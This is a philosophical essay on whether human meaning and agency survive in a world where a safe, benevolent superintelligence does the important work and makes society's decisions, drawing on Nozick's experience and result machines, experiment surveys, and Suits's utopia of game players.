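# Human meaning and agency in a world where superintelligent AI makes the important decisions

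## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Meaning in life is what makes a person's life significant or worthwhile, beyond its being pleasant or morally decent. Analytic philosophers have treated it as a distinct field only since about the 1980s, according to the June 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007). One branch of the field covers particular circumstances, such as midlife crises, virtual reality, the automation of labour and, most recently, superintelligence. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every field of thought. The question is whether people could still lead meaningful lives if such an AI did everything important better than they can and also made the important decisions.

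Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, sorts worries about AI and meaning by how far off they are. In the short term, AI takes over tasks within a job, and the worker is no longer crucial to the result. In the medium term, many people lose their jobs while others keep theirs. The usual reply to the medium-term worry is that paid work was never the only source of meaning. The philosopher John Danaher, for instance, argues that people can find excellence, social contribution, community and status in hobbies and volunteering. That reply weakens in the long term, when AI removes the need for most other activities too. For example, a volunteer at a food bank makes no social contribution if the food would have arrived anyway.

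### The premise

The popular version of the long-term worry is how people find meaning if they have a "magic genie that can do everything you want", as Elon Musk put it in a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted by Scripter. In the world this report considers, the AI does more than grant wishes, because it also decides what gets done.

The AI is safe, so it doesn't kill or oppress anyone, and well-meaning, so it gives people's interests real weight. It is better than people at everything important, including medicine, engineering, judging, research and teaching. It also makes the significant decisions, meaning those that shape a society's direction or the main conditions of many people's lives, such as which laws to have, how to spend public money and which diseases to tackle first. People keep their private choices, such as who their friends are, what they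 eat, which hobbies they take up and whether they marry. The line between the two is not sharp, because private choices can together shape a society's direction, as they do when they determine its birth rate, but there are enough clear cases on each side to work with.

Assuming that the AI is safe and well-meaning removes the usual reasons for fearing it. If something is still wrong with life in this world, the cause must be the arrangement itself, in which AI makes the important decisions.

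Superintelligent AI does not exist at the end of 2026, though AI already does a good deal of the research that produces new AI. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of that research AI performs. Anthropic's own figure was 26% "led" by its model Claude, as reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). A newer and more independent estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (the range is 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speed-up came from using its own AI. Anthropic redacted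 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a co-founder's reply in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that it based this on models it expects to have, not on current ones. The forecasts that Scripter collects differ widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pictured widespread human obsolescence by 2029, while the economist David Autor and colleagues, writing in 2021, expected industrialised countries to have more job openings than workers for two decades. Commentators also disagree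 about the handover of decisions to AI, which no one has measured. In *AI #196*, the newsletter writer thezvi describes critics who accuse Anthropic of planning for a handover, but he thinks the company has no plan.

### What people could lose

Philosophers of work have begun to distinguish the possible losses. According to Scripter, Danaher and Sven Nyholm wrote of "achievement gaps", which open when a person no longer plays a crucial role in producing something valuable. Knell and Rüther then added "striving gaps", where the process loses its worth as well as the result, and Rüther later generalised to many kinds of "meaningfulness gaps". If AI also governs, at least six possible losses need separate names: real doing (acting in the world rather than only seeming to), effort, achievement, being needed, control over one's own life, and a share in collective control. An achievement here is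 a result that a person brings about competently and through difficulty. A person is needed when their action meets a want of others that would otherwise go unmet or be met less well.

These can occur separately, as small changes to an everyday example show. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) illustrates acting out of love by describing how she stayed up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume for the next day's parade.

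Suppose the mother falls asleep at the table and dreams that she sews all night. She feels as if she worked hard, but she did nothing. If she instead owns a machine so good that she only has to steer the cloth through it, she makes the costume with almost no effort. If she sews by hand until dawn and the wings drop off on the front steps, she has worked hard without achieving what she set out to do. If the wings hold, but a grandmother had already posted a finer costume that the girl would have worn just as happily, the mother has achieved something difficult that nobody needed. In another version, the daughter has no other costume and the wings come out beautifully, but the school ordered the mother to spend the night sewing, so she had no say in how she spent her evening. Even if she had that choice and everything else described so far, she could still have no vote in the town meeting that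 decides whether to hold a parade.

Agency is the capacity to form aims, choose between options and bring about results through one's own action. Most items on the list involve it, so "the loss of human agency" could mean the loss of any of several things. A difficult hobby would give the mother effort and achievement again, but it would not make anyone need her or get her into the town meeting.

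### Value for its own sake

A thing has instrumental value if it is valuable for what it brings about, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. A dental drill has only instrumental value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most analytic philosophers take meaning to be a kind of final value that comes in degrees and differs from happiness and moral rightness. A scientific discovery or excellence in dancing can add meaning to a person's life without making them more virtuous. A stereotypical Mother Teresa, who gives up her own good for others, may gain meaning at the expense of her well-being.

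The distinction matters most for the claim, common in discussions of AI and purpose, that striving matters independently of outcomes. Suppose a cure for some disease arrives on the same day in two worlds. In the first, a team of researchers worked towards it for twenty years; in the second, an AI found it in an afternoon. The patients do equally well. If striving has only instrumental value, the worlds are equally good, because striving was a means to the cure and both worlds have the cure. Someone who thinks the first world contains something good that the second lacks is attributing final value to the striving.

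The benefits of hard work, such as skill, health and colleagues, don't support this claim, because they are outcomes too, and a capable and benevolent AI might supply them by another route. A defender of the claim has to argue that the work has value apart from these benefits. That value need not be large. Someone can believe that the researchers' twenty years had final value and still want the AI's cure if it would come a month sooner.

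The claim that striving has final value "independently of outcomes" is more plausible if it covers only striving for something worthwhile, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill forever, strives as hard as anyone, yet philosophers use him as the standard example of a meaningless existence.

There is some evidence that people value how a thing came about. Tubali's profile of Nyholm, *The hidden cost of letting AI make your life easier*, retells the story of Boris Eldagsen, who won a Sony photography prize in 2023 but declined it and disclosed that he had made the image with generative AI. The disclosure didn't change the picture, and Nyholm takes such cases to show that people care about more than the finished product. That seems right, but it doesn't establish final value, because a photography prize is partly a certificate of skill,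 and one can object to a misleading certificate for purely practical reasons.

### Three theories of meaning

What must be true of an activity for it to add meaning to a life? The survey chapter *Objectivism, Hybridism, and Subjectivism about Meaning in Life* separates the answers by the part that caring plays. For a pure subjectivist, caring about the thing in a suitable way is all it takes. For an objectivist, a thing can add meaning to the life of someone who does not care about it in the least. A hybrid theorist holds that the contribution depends both on the caring and on the objective value of what the person cares about. (Religious theories, which locate meaning in God or an immortal soul, form a separate family, and AI bears on them less directly.)

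Harry Frankfurt, an influential subjectivist, holds that a life is meaningful just to the extent that the person cares about or loves something. Other subjectivists tie meaning to reaching one's most highly ranked goals. These views imply that a man who devotes himself to long-distance spitting, and gets better at it, has a meaningful life. Critics think this refutes subjectivism, and they cite similar cases, including someone who takes care to keep exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a few subjectivists accept that such lives are meaningful.

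Subjectivism gives the most optimistic forecast for a world run by AI, because people could go on loving their gardens and their children however superior the AI was. The exceptions are people whose goals include being necessary. A surgeon who wants above all to save patients who would otherwise die could no longer achieve that goal. Scripter makes this argument for what he calls thick subjectivism, on which activities confer meaning because of the history that formed a person's identity and projects. It may be true that there are other sources of meaning, but telling the surgeon so at fifty-five may be of little use to her. However, his argument is about the transition and has less force for people who grow up after it. A more serious objection is that subjectivism makes the problem too easy, since it would count the problem as solved if the AI could coax everybody into a passion for collecting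 string.

Objectivists disagree about what has the required value, so their forecasts differ. For consequentialists such as Peter Singer, meaning comes from promoting good consequences. Their forecast is bleak, at least if a person's effect is measured against what would have happened otherwise, because the AI would have brought about the same good or more. Thaddeus Metz ties meaning to exercising one's rational nature in exceptional ways. The usual examples are Einstein's physics, Mandela's politics and Picasso's painting. Metz allows that caring can add to meaning but does not require it, so a Mother Teresa who found her charity work tedious would still have had a somewhat significant life. People who reason and create still exercise their rational nature even when a machine does both better, so on this theory a good deal of meaning survives. It is uncertain, though, whether "exceptional"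 means exceptional among people, in which case some lives will still qualify, or exceptional in a comparison that includes the AI, in which case none will.

The consequentialist's bleak forecast has the same structure as an older argument, which holds that if the universe already contains infinite value, nothing anyone does can add to the total, so no life matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records one reply, that meaning may come from being the source of some value even where the total stays the same. This reply also applies to the forecast. A wowho pulls a child out of a river did save that child, even though a rescue drone was ten seconds behind her. But the reply is probably weaker here, since most people would think her act mattered more without the drone.

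The best-known hybrid view is Wolf's, summed up in the slogan that meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness. On this view, someone who loves doing crossword puzzles all day doesn't get meaning from them because they aren't a worthy enough object, and someone bored by a worthy project doesn't get meaning from it either. The book version of *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (Wolf 2010) adds that someone who loves a worthy object must also be "able to do something about it or with it", so admiring good music from an armchair is not enough.

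In a world run by AI, the first two conditions can still be met, because people will still find things gripping, and philosophy, music and friends will be as worthy as before. Whether lives are meaningful therefore depends on what counts as doing something. In her lectures Wolf says that one may create the valued thing, protect it, promote it, honour it or otherwise actively affirm it. AI makes people superfluous in creating and protecting, but honouring and affirming are not competitive, and nobody can do them on another's behalf. On that generous reading, Wolf's theory predicts that many lives will be meaningful. *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* quotes a later, more demanding formula of hers, on which a meaningful life is "at least somewhat successfully engaged" in projects of positive value. The paper takes positive value to mean goodness or benefit produced beyond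 the person living the life. If it has to be benefit that would not have come about otherwise, the hybrid view is close to the consequentialist's.

Nearly all these theories assume that meaning requires agency of some kind. Some dissenters hold that being loved, or even resting, can give a life some meaning, and an AI that did all the work would not prevent either.

The theories deal much less with who governs. The closest thing to a developed debate on that subject is about God. Some philosophers, including Guy Kahane, have argued that life might have less meaning in a world with a perfectly good superior being, because people would be like servants to a master or children to a parent and would have to defer to its aims. T. J. Mawson accepts that people would lose the meaning that comes from being their own boss, but holds that God would make greater sorts of meaning available, for a net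 gain. Both arguments can also be made about a benevolent AI. There, the complaint is usually called domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere in one's choices without having to answer to one's interests, even if it never interferes.

### Who works and who decides

AI can take over work, decisions, both or neither, which gives four kinds of world. The table sorts nine cases into these kinds: thought experiments, imagined societies, real precedents and proposals.

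| | People make the significant decisions | AI makes the significant decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **People do the important work** | Roughly the world up to now. People hold the jobs and govern themselves, well or badly. *Chess and Go after machines surpassed the players* | People carry out plans that AI draws up. They are busy and useful, and have no say in what the work is for. *None of the nine* |
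| **AI does the important work** | People choose the ends and machines deliver them. *Nozick's experience machine and result machine; Suits's utopia of game players; mathematics when AI proves the theorems first; life when nobody's work is needed; people who keep the authority but follow the AI's advice; worlds in which some decisions are reserved for humans* | The premise. People have private lives, and everything else is in the AI's hands. *Bostrom's solved world; Banks's Culture* |

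Some of these placements are approximate. Chess and Go belong at the top left because players still make their own moves and people still run the tournaments, although a machine would play better. The experience machine fits its cell only loosely, since the customer chooses the experiences and nothing happens outside his head. Suits's utopia could go in either of the lower cells, because his argument about games does not depend on who governs. Bostrom's world goes at the bottom right because, in what he calls the post-instrumental condition, human effort is not needed for any practical purpose, which would include governing.

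At least one small, real case fits the empty cell. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a Google DeepMind employee sat at the board and placed the stones for it. In Tubali's profile, Nyholm discusses this man, who did not understand the strategy and did not need to be a skilled player. He was needed, and he really did move the stones, but nobody thought he had won anything.

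Comparing neighbouring cells separates the two halves of the premise. The lower cells differ only in who decides. A person who finds life equally empty in both is reacting to the loss of work, and giving people back the vote would not help. A person who objects only to the right-hand one is reacting to the loss of control. The hardest case to place is the one where people keep formal control, the recognised authority to decide, but follow the AI's advice. Real control also requires the understanding and power to change the outcome and to take back what one has delegated. Without it, these people belong in the left-hand column only in a formal sense.

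## Nozick's experience machine and result machine

The experience machine is the best-known thought experiment about whether anything matters in a life besides how it feels. The American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in a four-paragraph digression in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuropsychologists offer to float a person in a tank for life, with electrodes attached to the brain, and to supply any experiences the person wants, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years the person comes out briefly to choose the next set of experiences from a large library. While in the tank, the person believes that everything is really happening. Nobody has to stay outside for other people's sake, because the others can plug in too.

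Nozick was arguing against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain ultimately make a life better or worse for the person living it. A hedonist seems committed to plugging into the machine. Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and he gives three reasons in the text reprinted as *The Experience Machine* (Nozick 1974). People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly, neither kind nor unkind. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

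Nozick then imagines further machines, each supplying something the earlier ones lacked. A transformation machine turns its users into the sort of people they would like to be. He thinks nobody would use it to become brave and witty and then enter the experience machine, so something besides experience and character must matter. Perhaps people want to make a difference in the world, and he proposes the result machine to meet that wish.

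### The result machine

The result machine produces in the world any result its user would have produced. Suppose a woman would have spent ten years writing a history of her town. The machine makes the book appear on the library shelf, with exactly the sentences she would have written, and her neighbours read it and learn from it. The machine also contributes to joint efforts. If four people are pushing a car out of the snow, it adds the force she would have added, in the direction she would have pushed.

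A superintelligence that does everything for people is much more like the result machine than the tank. In the tank, nothing gets done, and the customer is deceived and alone. When AI does the important work, patients really recover, everyone knows that AI cured them, and people still have their real friends. Most of Nozick's complaints about the tank therefore don't apply. People are in contact with reality and can be kind or witty at dinner, but they may have fewer occasions for courage, and they haven't done the important work themselves.

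The result machine differs from a superintelligence in two ways. The historian's machine produces the book she would have written, with her choice of subject and her mistakes, while a superintelligence would write a better one, so refusing the AI would leave the town with a worse history. The result machine also takes its aims from its user, whereas the AI in this report's premise decides what is worth doing as well. The thought experiment therefore covers only the loss of doing things oneself, not the loss of control over what is done.

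Nozick says very little about the result machine and declines to pursue the details. He doesn't state outright that people would refuse to use it. He finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines. He suggests it may be a mistake to keep looking for one more function the machines lack. Perhaps people want to live, which he points out is an active verb, and no machine can do that for them.

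### From refusal to final value

Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, compares the passage to a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in it. Applied to the result machine, the argument most relevant to AI goes like this:

1. A result machine would bring about everything that a person would have brought about, and other machines could add whatever experiences and character the person wanted.
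2. Most people would still be reluctant to let such machines take over their lives.
3. The best explanation of this reluctance is that people value doing things themselves, for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of so many people valuing something for its own sake is that it has final value.
5. So doing things oneself probably has final value.

The first premise is a stipulation. The fourth moves from what people want to what is worth wanting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people valuing something, such as wealth, doesn't entail that it is valuable, or that a person who doesn't care about it is mistaken. The argument therefore has to appeal to the best explanation and can't claim to be a proof.

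A rival explanation is that doing things oneself has no value apart from its results, but people have come to want it for its own sake, as a miser comes to want money. Until now, it has often been the only way to get things done, and it has kept people skilled and hard to exploit. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes how such experience could distort judgments about an imagined case. He adopts an account of intuition in which the brain matches the case to the most similar real experiences and reacts to those, including features the philosopher has excluded. People who imagine a perfectly reliable result machine may therefore be reacting to the common experience of someone taking over a task and doing it badly.

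Nozick returns to the experience machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), where he holds that connection to reality matters whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it matters. He denies that the machine is defective merely because it fails to give people what they desire. Here he asserts the fourth premise more confidently, but he doesn't rule out the rival explanation.

### Experiments on refusing and leaving the machine

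Hedonists have mostly attacked the third premise, using surveys about the experience machine. They mainly suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. According to Weijers, people value a prospective gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. When experimenters gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then let them swap, only about 10% did. The same bias might lead people to refuse the machine simply because it would replace the life they know.

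The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the question. He asked undergraduates who had not studied philosophy to imagine a stranger at the door telling them that their whole life had been a computer program and offering to unplug them. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 46% chose to stay in the machine when they were told nothing about their real life. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% stayed, and when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. Each group had only 24 students, according to Weijers's 2018 workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality in the reversed case, but doesn't mention that this was the prison group.

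De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether it is real or virtual, and *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion to the explanation. But his figures don't rule out that people also value reality. In the reversed case, status quo bias favours staying in the machine, yet just over half of the uninformed group wanted to leave. Some may have been curious or hoping for something better, and with 24 people the result could easily have gone the other way. Still, if the students had cared only about pleasure and familiarity, nearly all of them would probably have stayed.

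Leaving the machine might also mean losing everyone one knows, as Basil Smith objected in 2011. In his own survey of a more varied group in two countries, 71% chose to stay, compared with 59% in the closest of De Brigard's versions, which stressed that life outside would be quite different.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to design a version free of these distortions. In August 2012 he surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students, each of whom read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 13 (16%) said they would plug in. His revised version concerns a stranger called Boris, who learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one permanently, and the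 students had to say which was better for him, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Of the 77 who read this version, about 55% chose the machine. Weijers concluded that a fairer scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter to well-being.

Hedonists also attribute the refusals to distrust of the machine. In Weijers's survey, about a third of those who refused Nozick's original machine gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction. Another 10%, by his count, exaggerated it into something frightening. Distrust can't explain the whole result, because even without those answers, refusers outnumber accepters by about 37 to 13. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent these failures of imagination. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they affected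 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

In his 1989 version, Nozick tried to prevent distrust by having friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines. The assumption that a superintelligence is safe and well-meaning serves the same purpose, and readers may find it just as hard to believe. Some of the unease about a world run by AI is probably doubt that the AI would be benevolent. That doubt is sensible, but it isn't evidence that doing things has final value.

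Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) changed the means of delivery and found that 29% of people would accept an experience machine but 53% would accept an experience pill. One explanation is that pills are more familiar than tanks. Another is that the pill changes how people feel while still letting them meet real people and do real things. The second explanation fits Nozick's view, since it implies that many people will accept artificial pleasure if they can continue their real lives. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

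In later surveys of Americans recruited online, presented in the 2018 slides, Weijers again put the choice in the first person and described the machine more clearly. Of 140 people, 42% said they should accept a permanent place in it, compared with 16% of his students. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already plugged into machines of their own, 68% accepted. Much of what people want from reality therefore appears to be the company of particular people. A result machine would leave that company intact, as would a superintelligence that does all the work.

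### The answer to the hedonist

Rowland (2017) argues in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that hedonism doesn't follow if most people choose the machine for Boris, because the machine also offers him much more pleasure. Someone can think that reality has value of its own and that a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this view, since far more people chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco.

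Rowland therefore gave 81 people recruited online a version in which both lives were equally long and happy. Seventy-three, or 90%, said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Hedonism implies that the choice makes no difference to Boris, so these responses look like strong evidence against hedonism.

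Critics object that the survey did not offer "equally good" as an answer, although Rowland notes that only one of the 73 respondents wrote that it made no difference, and that most explained why reality mattered in itself. A second objection, the freebie problem, is harder to answer. When the two lives are equally pleasant, choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, so even a person who is 95% sure of hedonism should choose it in case hedonism is false. The preference for reality could therefore be very weak. This limits what the result shows about how strongly people are attached to reality, but it does not support the claim that they have no attachment to it.

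The hedonist's reply thus weakens Nozick's argument without refuting its conclusion. Surveys in which the machine offers more pleasure show that many people will give up reality in exchange, and Rowland's shows that few will do so without such a gain. All of these questions concern well-being, or what is best for a person, so a respondent could consistently think that Boris would be better off in the machine but that his life there would have less meaning. Surveys about Boris's interests therefore can't establish that hedonism is true of everything that matters in a life. If it were, there would be nothing to regret in a world of engineered bliss of the kind Bostrom discusses.

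### How much doing is worth

This evidence is hard to apply to a world where AI does everything important, because "reality" covers several things. Boris in the machine loses true beliefs and real companions as well as real action. None of these surveys tested the result machine, which takes away only the action.

A change of wording between two of Weijers's surveys comes closest to testing whether people value making real decisions. In 2011 he told participants that a person in the machine "still made autonomous decisions". In 2012 he told a different group that this was only how it felt, and that the person "didn't really do these things". With the first wording, 60% of 124 students chose the machine for Boris, compared with 55% of 77 with the second. Because the groups were different and the gap is small enough to be chance, the results show at most that removing real decisions did not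 put many people off. Perhaps they care little about actually doing things, or perhaps they missed this detail in a long description.

Ordinary behaviour suggests that people care about doing only some things themselves. A dishwasher is a small result machine, and hardly anyone misses washing dishes by hand. Yet someone who is glad to have one might be appalled by a device that raised her children exactly as she would have, even if they turned out the same. If doing things ourselves is valuable for its own sake, this is probably true only of some activities, and Nozick's argument gives no rule for identifying them.

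It also gives no way to measure that value. In 1989 Nozick asked how anyone could estimate percentages when weighing happiness against everything else that matters. The surveys haven't supplied any, because people's answers change with how much pleasure the machine offers and who else has plugged in. So people's reluctance to let machines live their lives for them gives them, at most, a reason to value doing some things themselves. The historian has that reason to write her own book, but it may be too weak to justify giving the town a worse one.

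## Suits's utopia of game players

A historian could still write her own history of a town after a superintelligence had written a better one, because she enjoyed the work. The philosopher Bernard Suits's account in *The Grasshopper* (1978) implies that she would be playing a game. Suits thought that people in a perfect world would strive only in games, and that no life could be better than theirs. If he is right, effort and achievement can survive in a world where AI does everything important, because people can set themselves obstacles whenever they like.

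The book is a dialogue, which the New Statesman (2019) calls an affectionate parody of Plato. Its hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ants stored food. Winter is coming and he is about to starve, but he refuses to work. He thinks playing games is the most valuable thing anyone can do, and he spends his last days explaining why.

### The definition

Ludwig Wittgenstein used games as his main example of a concept that nobody can define. He thought that chess, football and patience resemble each other in various ways but have no single feature in common. Suits replied with a four-part definition, which golf illustrates well.

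The prelusory goal (from *ludus*, Latin for a game) is a state of affairs that can be described and brought about without playing. In golf, that state is a ball in a hole. The lusory means are the ways of reaching the goal that the rules permit, such as hitting the ball with a club from wherever it lies. The constitutive rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. Carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in would be easiest, so golf forbids it. Golfers still try to be efficient within the rules by taking as few strokes as they can.

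The last part of the definition is the lusory attitude, which means accepting the rules only because they make the activity possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a harvester also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing, since he would buy the machine if he had the money. Suits summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

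The Marginalian (2026) retells Suits's account of the people who ruin games for others. A cheat wants the goal but ignores the rules, like a golfer who nudges the ball with his foot. A trifler obeys the rules but doesn't try for the goal, and might aim at ducks instead. A spoilsport respects neither, and might drive the golf cart across the green.

On this definition, better machines create more games, because an obstacle is unnecessary when there is an easy way round it. A superintelligence would provide an easy way round nearly everything. Harvesting by hand becomes a game when a farmer who owns a harvester uses a scythe instead because he likes using it.

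### A world with nothing left to strive for

In Suits's utopia, people can have any material thing they want. As Danaher describes it on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), someone who needs a house only has to think of one, and mind-reading machines will build it. Suits also assumes that everybody is in perfect mental health and has all the company and lovers they want.

He then asks what these people could strive for. They don't need to earn a living. They have no good deeds to do, because nobody is in need and nobody does wrong. Suits thinks they would have no art either, since art draws on conflict and longing, and no science or philosophy, since every question has already been answered. They could still enjoy lying in the sun, but they would have no reason to make an effort. They need an activity that is worth doing for its own sake and that involves working towards something.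 Games meet both conditions, so Suits concludes that games are what would make life in utopia worth living.

Suits eliminates the alternatives too quickly. Wealth wouldn't stop people from grieving, or from loving someone who doesn't love them back, so artists would still have material. Suits can deny this only by treating lovers as a commodity for the machines to supply. Even if a machine has proved a theorem, each person who wants to understand the proof still has to work through it. Suits allows that games need not fill all of people's time. His argument makes it plausible that most striving would take place in games, which is a weaker conclusion than that people would do nothing but play them.

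Suits also counts many activities as games. One of his utopians, John Striver, grows bored and decides to build a house by carpentry, choosing a design that is hard for him but within his ability. Another, William Seeker, works on scientific problems without looking up the solutions. Both men have a prelusory goal (a house, an answer) and accept a rule against the quickest way of reaching it, so both are playing a game. Suits says that every trade that survived in utopia would become a sport, including business administration and jurisprudence. If so, people governed by an AI could still hold parliamentary debates, with real speeches and close votes, although the result would change nothing.

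The Grasshopper ends with the fear that people like Striver and Seeker will realize they are only playing and feel that their whole lives have been for nothing. To go on, they would have to persuade themselves that carpentry and science were vital to human survival. He suspects that most people can't find life worth living unless they believe they are doing something useful. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), a profile of the sports philosopher Deborah Vossen's work, describes this as a choice between "delusion and oblivion". Vossen looks for a way out in the experience of being "in the zone", when a player is wholly absorbed in the activity.

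The fear is partly that the work has no worth once nobody needs it, and partly that people who know nobody needs it couldn't go on caring about it. On Wolf's theory, meaning requires both worth and caring, so Striver's life would be meaningless if either part of the fear proved justified.

### Why difficulty might be good in itself

Thomas Hurka defends the worth of playing games in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006). He considers games one good among others and rejects the view that they are the highest good. He limits his claim to good games, which are hard but not impossible, so it excludes rock, paper, scissors.

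Hurka begins with what makes something an achievement. Tying a shoelace isn't one, unless a disability makes it hard, and building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale. Hurka thinks difficulty explains most of these differences. Many philosophers believe that achievements are good in themselves, which gives them a reason to think the same of difficulty.

He also infers that a match between mind and world is good in itself, since this is what Nozick's experience machine lacks. Knowledge is such a match because a person's beliefs fit the world, and achievement is one because the person makes the world fit a goal, with good reason to expect success. He thinks the best achievements have the most complex structure of means and ends.

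He illustrates this with a scoring system, which he admits is artificial. Each goal a person achieves counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated successes are worth seven units. Suppose instead that four of them were steps towards two others, two for each, and that those two were steps towards the seventh. The four are still worth one unit each, but the two in the middle are worth three each and the last is worth seven, for a total of seventeen. If the person fails to achieve the seventh, the total falls to ten. A complex plan is also harder to carry out, because it can go wrong in more places and usually requires more kinds of skill. A good golfer, for example, has to drive the ball a long way, escape from bunkers, putt accurately and plan ahead.

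The scores express Hurka's view but don't support it. A sceptic can agree that the seven connected goals are harder to achieve and still deny that achieving them is better. She can also answer the point about achievement by saying that difficulty only makes an achievement impressive, and that its value comes entirely from its goal. Evil goals are a problem for Hurka too, since organising a genocide is difficult and the difficulty doesn't seem to make it any better. He is prepared to say that difficulty adds value only where the goal is good or neutral, which still lets it add value to golf, because golf's goal is neutral.

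Still, Hurka's view handles some cases well. He denies significant value to repetitive achievements, so the man who keeps exactly 3,732 hairs on his head achieves little of value. He is very precise, but all his steps are of the same kind. A cabinetmaker's work would have much more value, as most people would expect.

Hurka finds a further good in the lusory attitude. He follows Aristotle and several later philosophers in holding that if something is good, it is also good to love it for what makes it good. A golfer who plays purely for money accepts the rules to get paid and misses this second good. An amateur accepts them because they make the game difficult, so she does something good and loves it for the right reason. In Suits's utopia, where money is useless, all the players would be amateurs.

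John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of *Games and the Good*, thinks the main good in games is play, not achievement. If he is right, less depends on whether difficulty has value, and machines are even less of a threat, since no machine can do a person's playing for her. *Games and the Good Life* defends a mixture of play and achievement.

### How games compare with work that matters

Hurka also holds that a game is worth less than an equally difficult activity with a worthwhile result. He compares winning a high-level chess tournament with political action that frees a nation from oppression. If the two are equally complex, he thinks the political action is a better thing to have done, even apart from its greater benefits to others. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of someone who spends a lifetime working to preserve Venice and dies before learning whether it survives. If those efforts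 save the city, that person's life went better than if the city had been destroyed.

So Suits's utopia lacks something valuable. People there could play at medicine by following all the procedures doctors follow now, but anyone they cured could have been cured by pressing a button. Hurka doesn't think this makes utopia worse overall. G. E. Moore pointed out that the best possible world would contain no compassion for real pain, because it would contain no real pain, and nobody would bring back pain to have the compassion.

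Hurka calls the goals of games trivial, which is true of getting a ball into a hole but not of building Striver's house. A family could live in the house, and they might be fond of it because he built it. But his work cannot make anyone better housed than they would have been without him. The loss therefore depends on what the machines could do instead, and Hurka assumes this when he says that utopia excludes producing goods "that would not otherwise exist".

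### Caring about a goal that doesn't matter

Whether people can care about something they know to be unnecessary is partly a psychological question. The most useful account is C. Thi Nguyen's *Games and the Art of Agency*, which distinguishes two kinds of player. An achievement player has a lasting interest in winning, perhaps for its own sake or for the prize money. A striving player temporarily adopts the goal of winning because she wants the struggle of pursuing it.

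Suppose two friends play a board game. Both try hard to win, but they would be disappointed if one of them won in five minutes, and the next morning neither cares who won. They wanted two hours of scheming, and they could only have that by wanting to win while they played. Nguyen therefore denies that a game's goals are arbitrary, since designers choose them, along with the players' abilities, to produce a particular kind of activity. Much of the value lies in how it feels to act within the game, for instance in the elegance of a move that solves the problem exactly.

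In a symposium on Nguyen's book, Hurka (2022) agrees that games provide such experiences but doubts that these experiences account for as much of the value as difficult achievement does. In an earlier draft of his review, Hurka notes that Nguyen himself ties the appeal of most games to a suitable level of difficulty. Nguyen answers in *Defending Games* that the value of achievement alone can't explain the variety of ways people play. He seems right. If achievement were all that counted, people would always choose the hardest game they had a chance of winning, but many prefer an undemanding card game with friends.

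Striving play is an alternative to both delusion and oblivion. The friends know that their board game is unimportant, and knowing this doesn't spoil their evening. Striver could build his house in the same way, spending all morning absorbed in a difficult joint without believing that anyone needs the house. People already play chess this way, even though machines have long been better at it.

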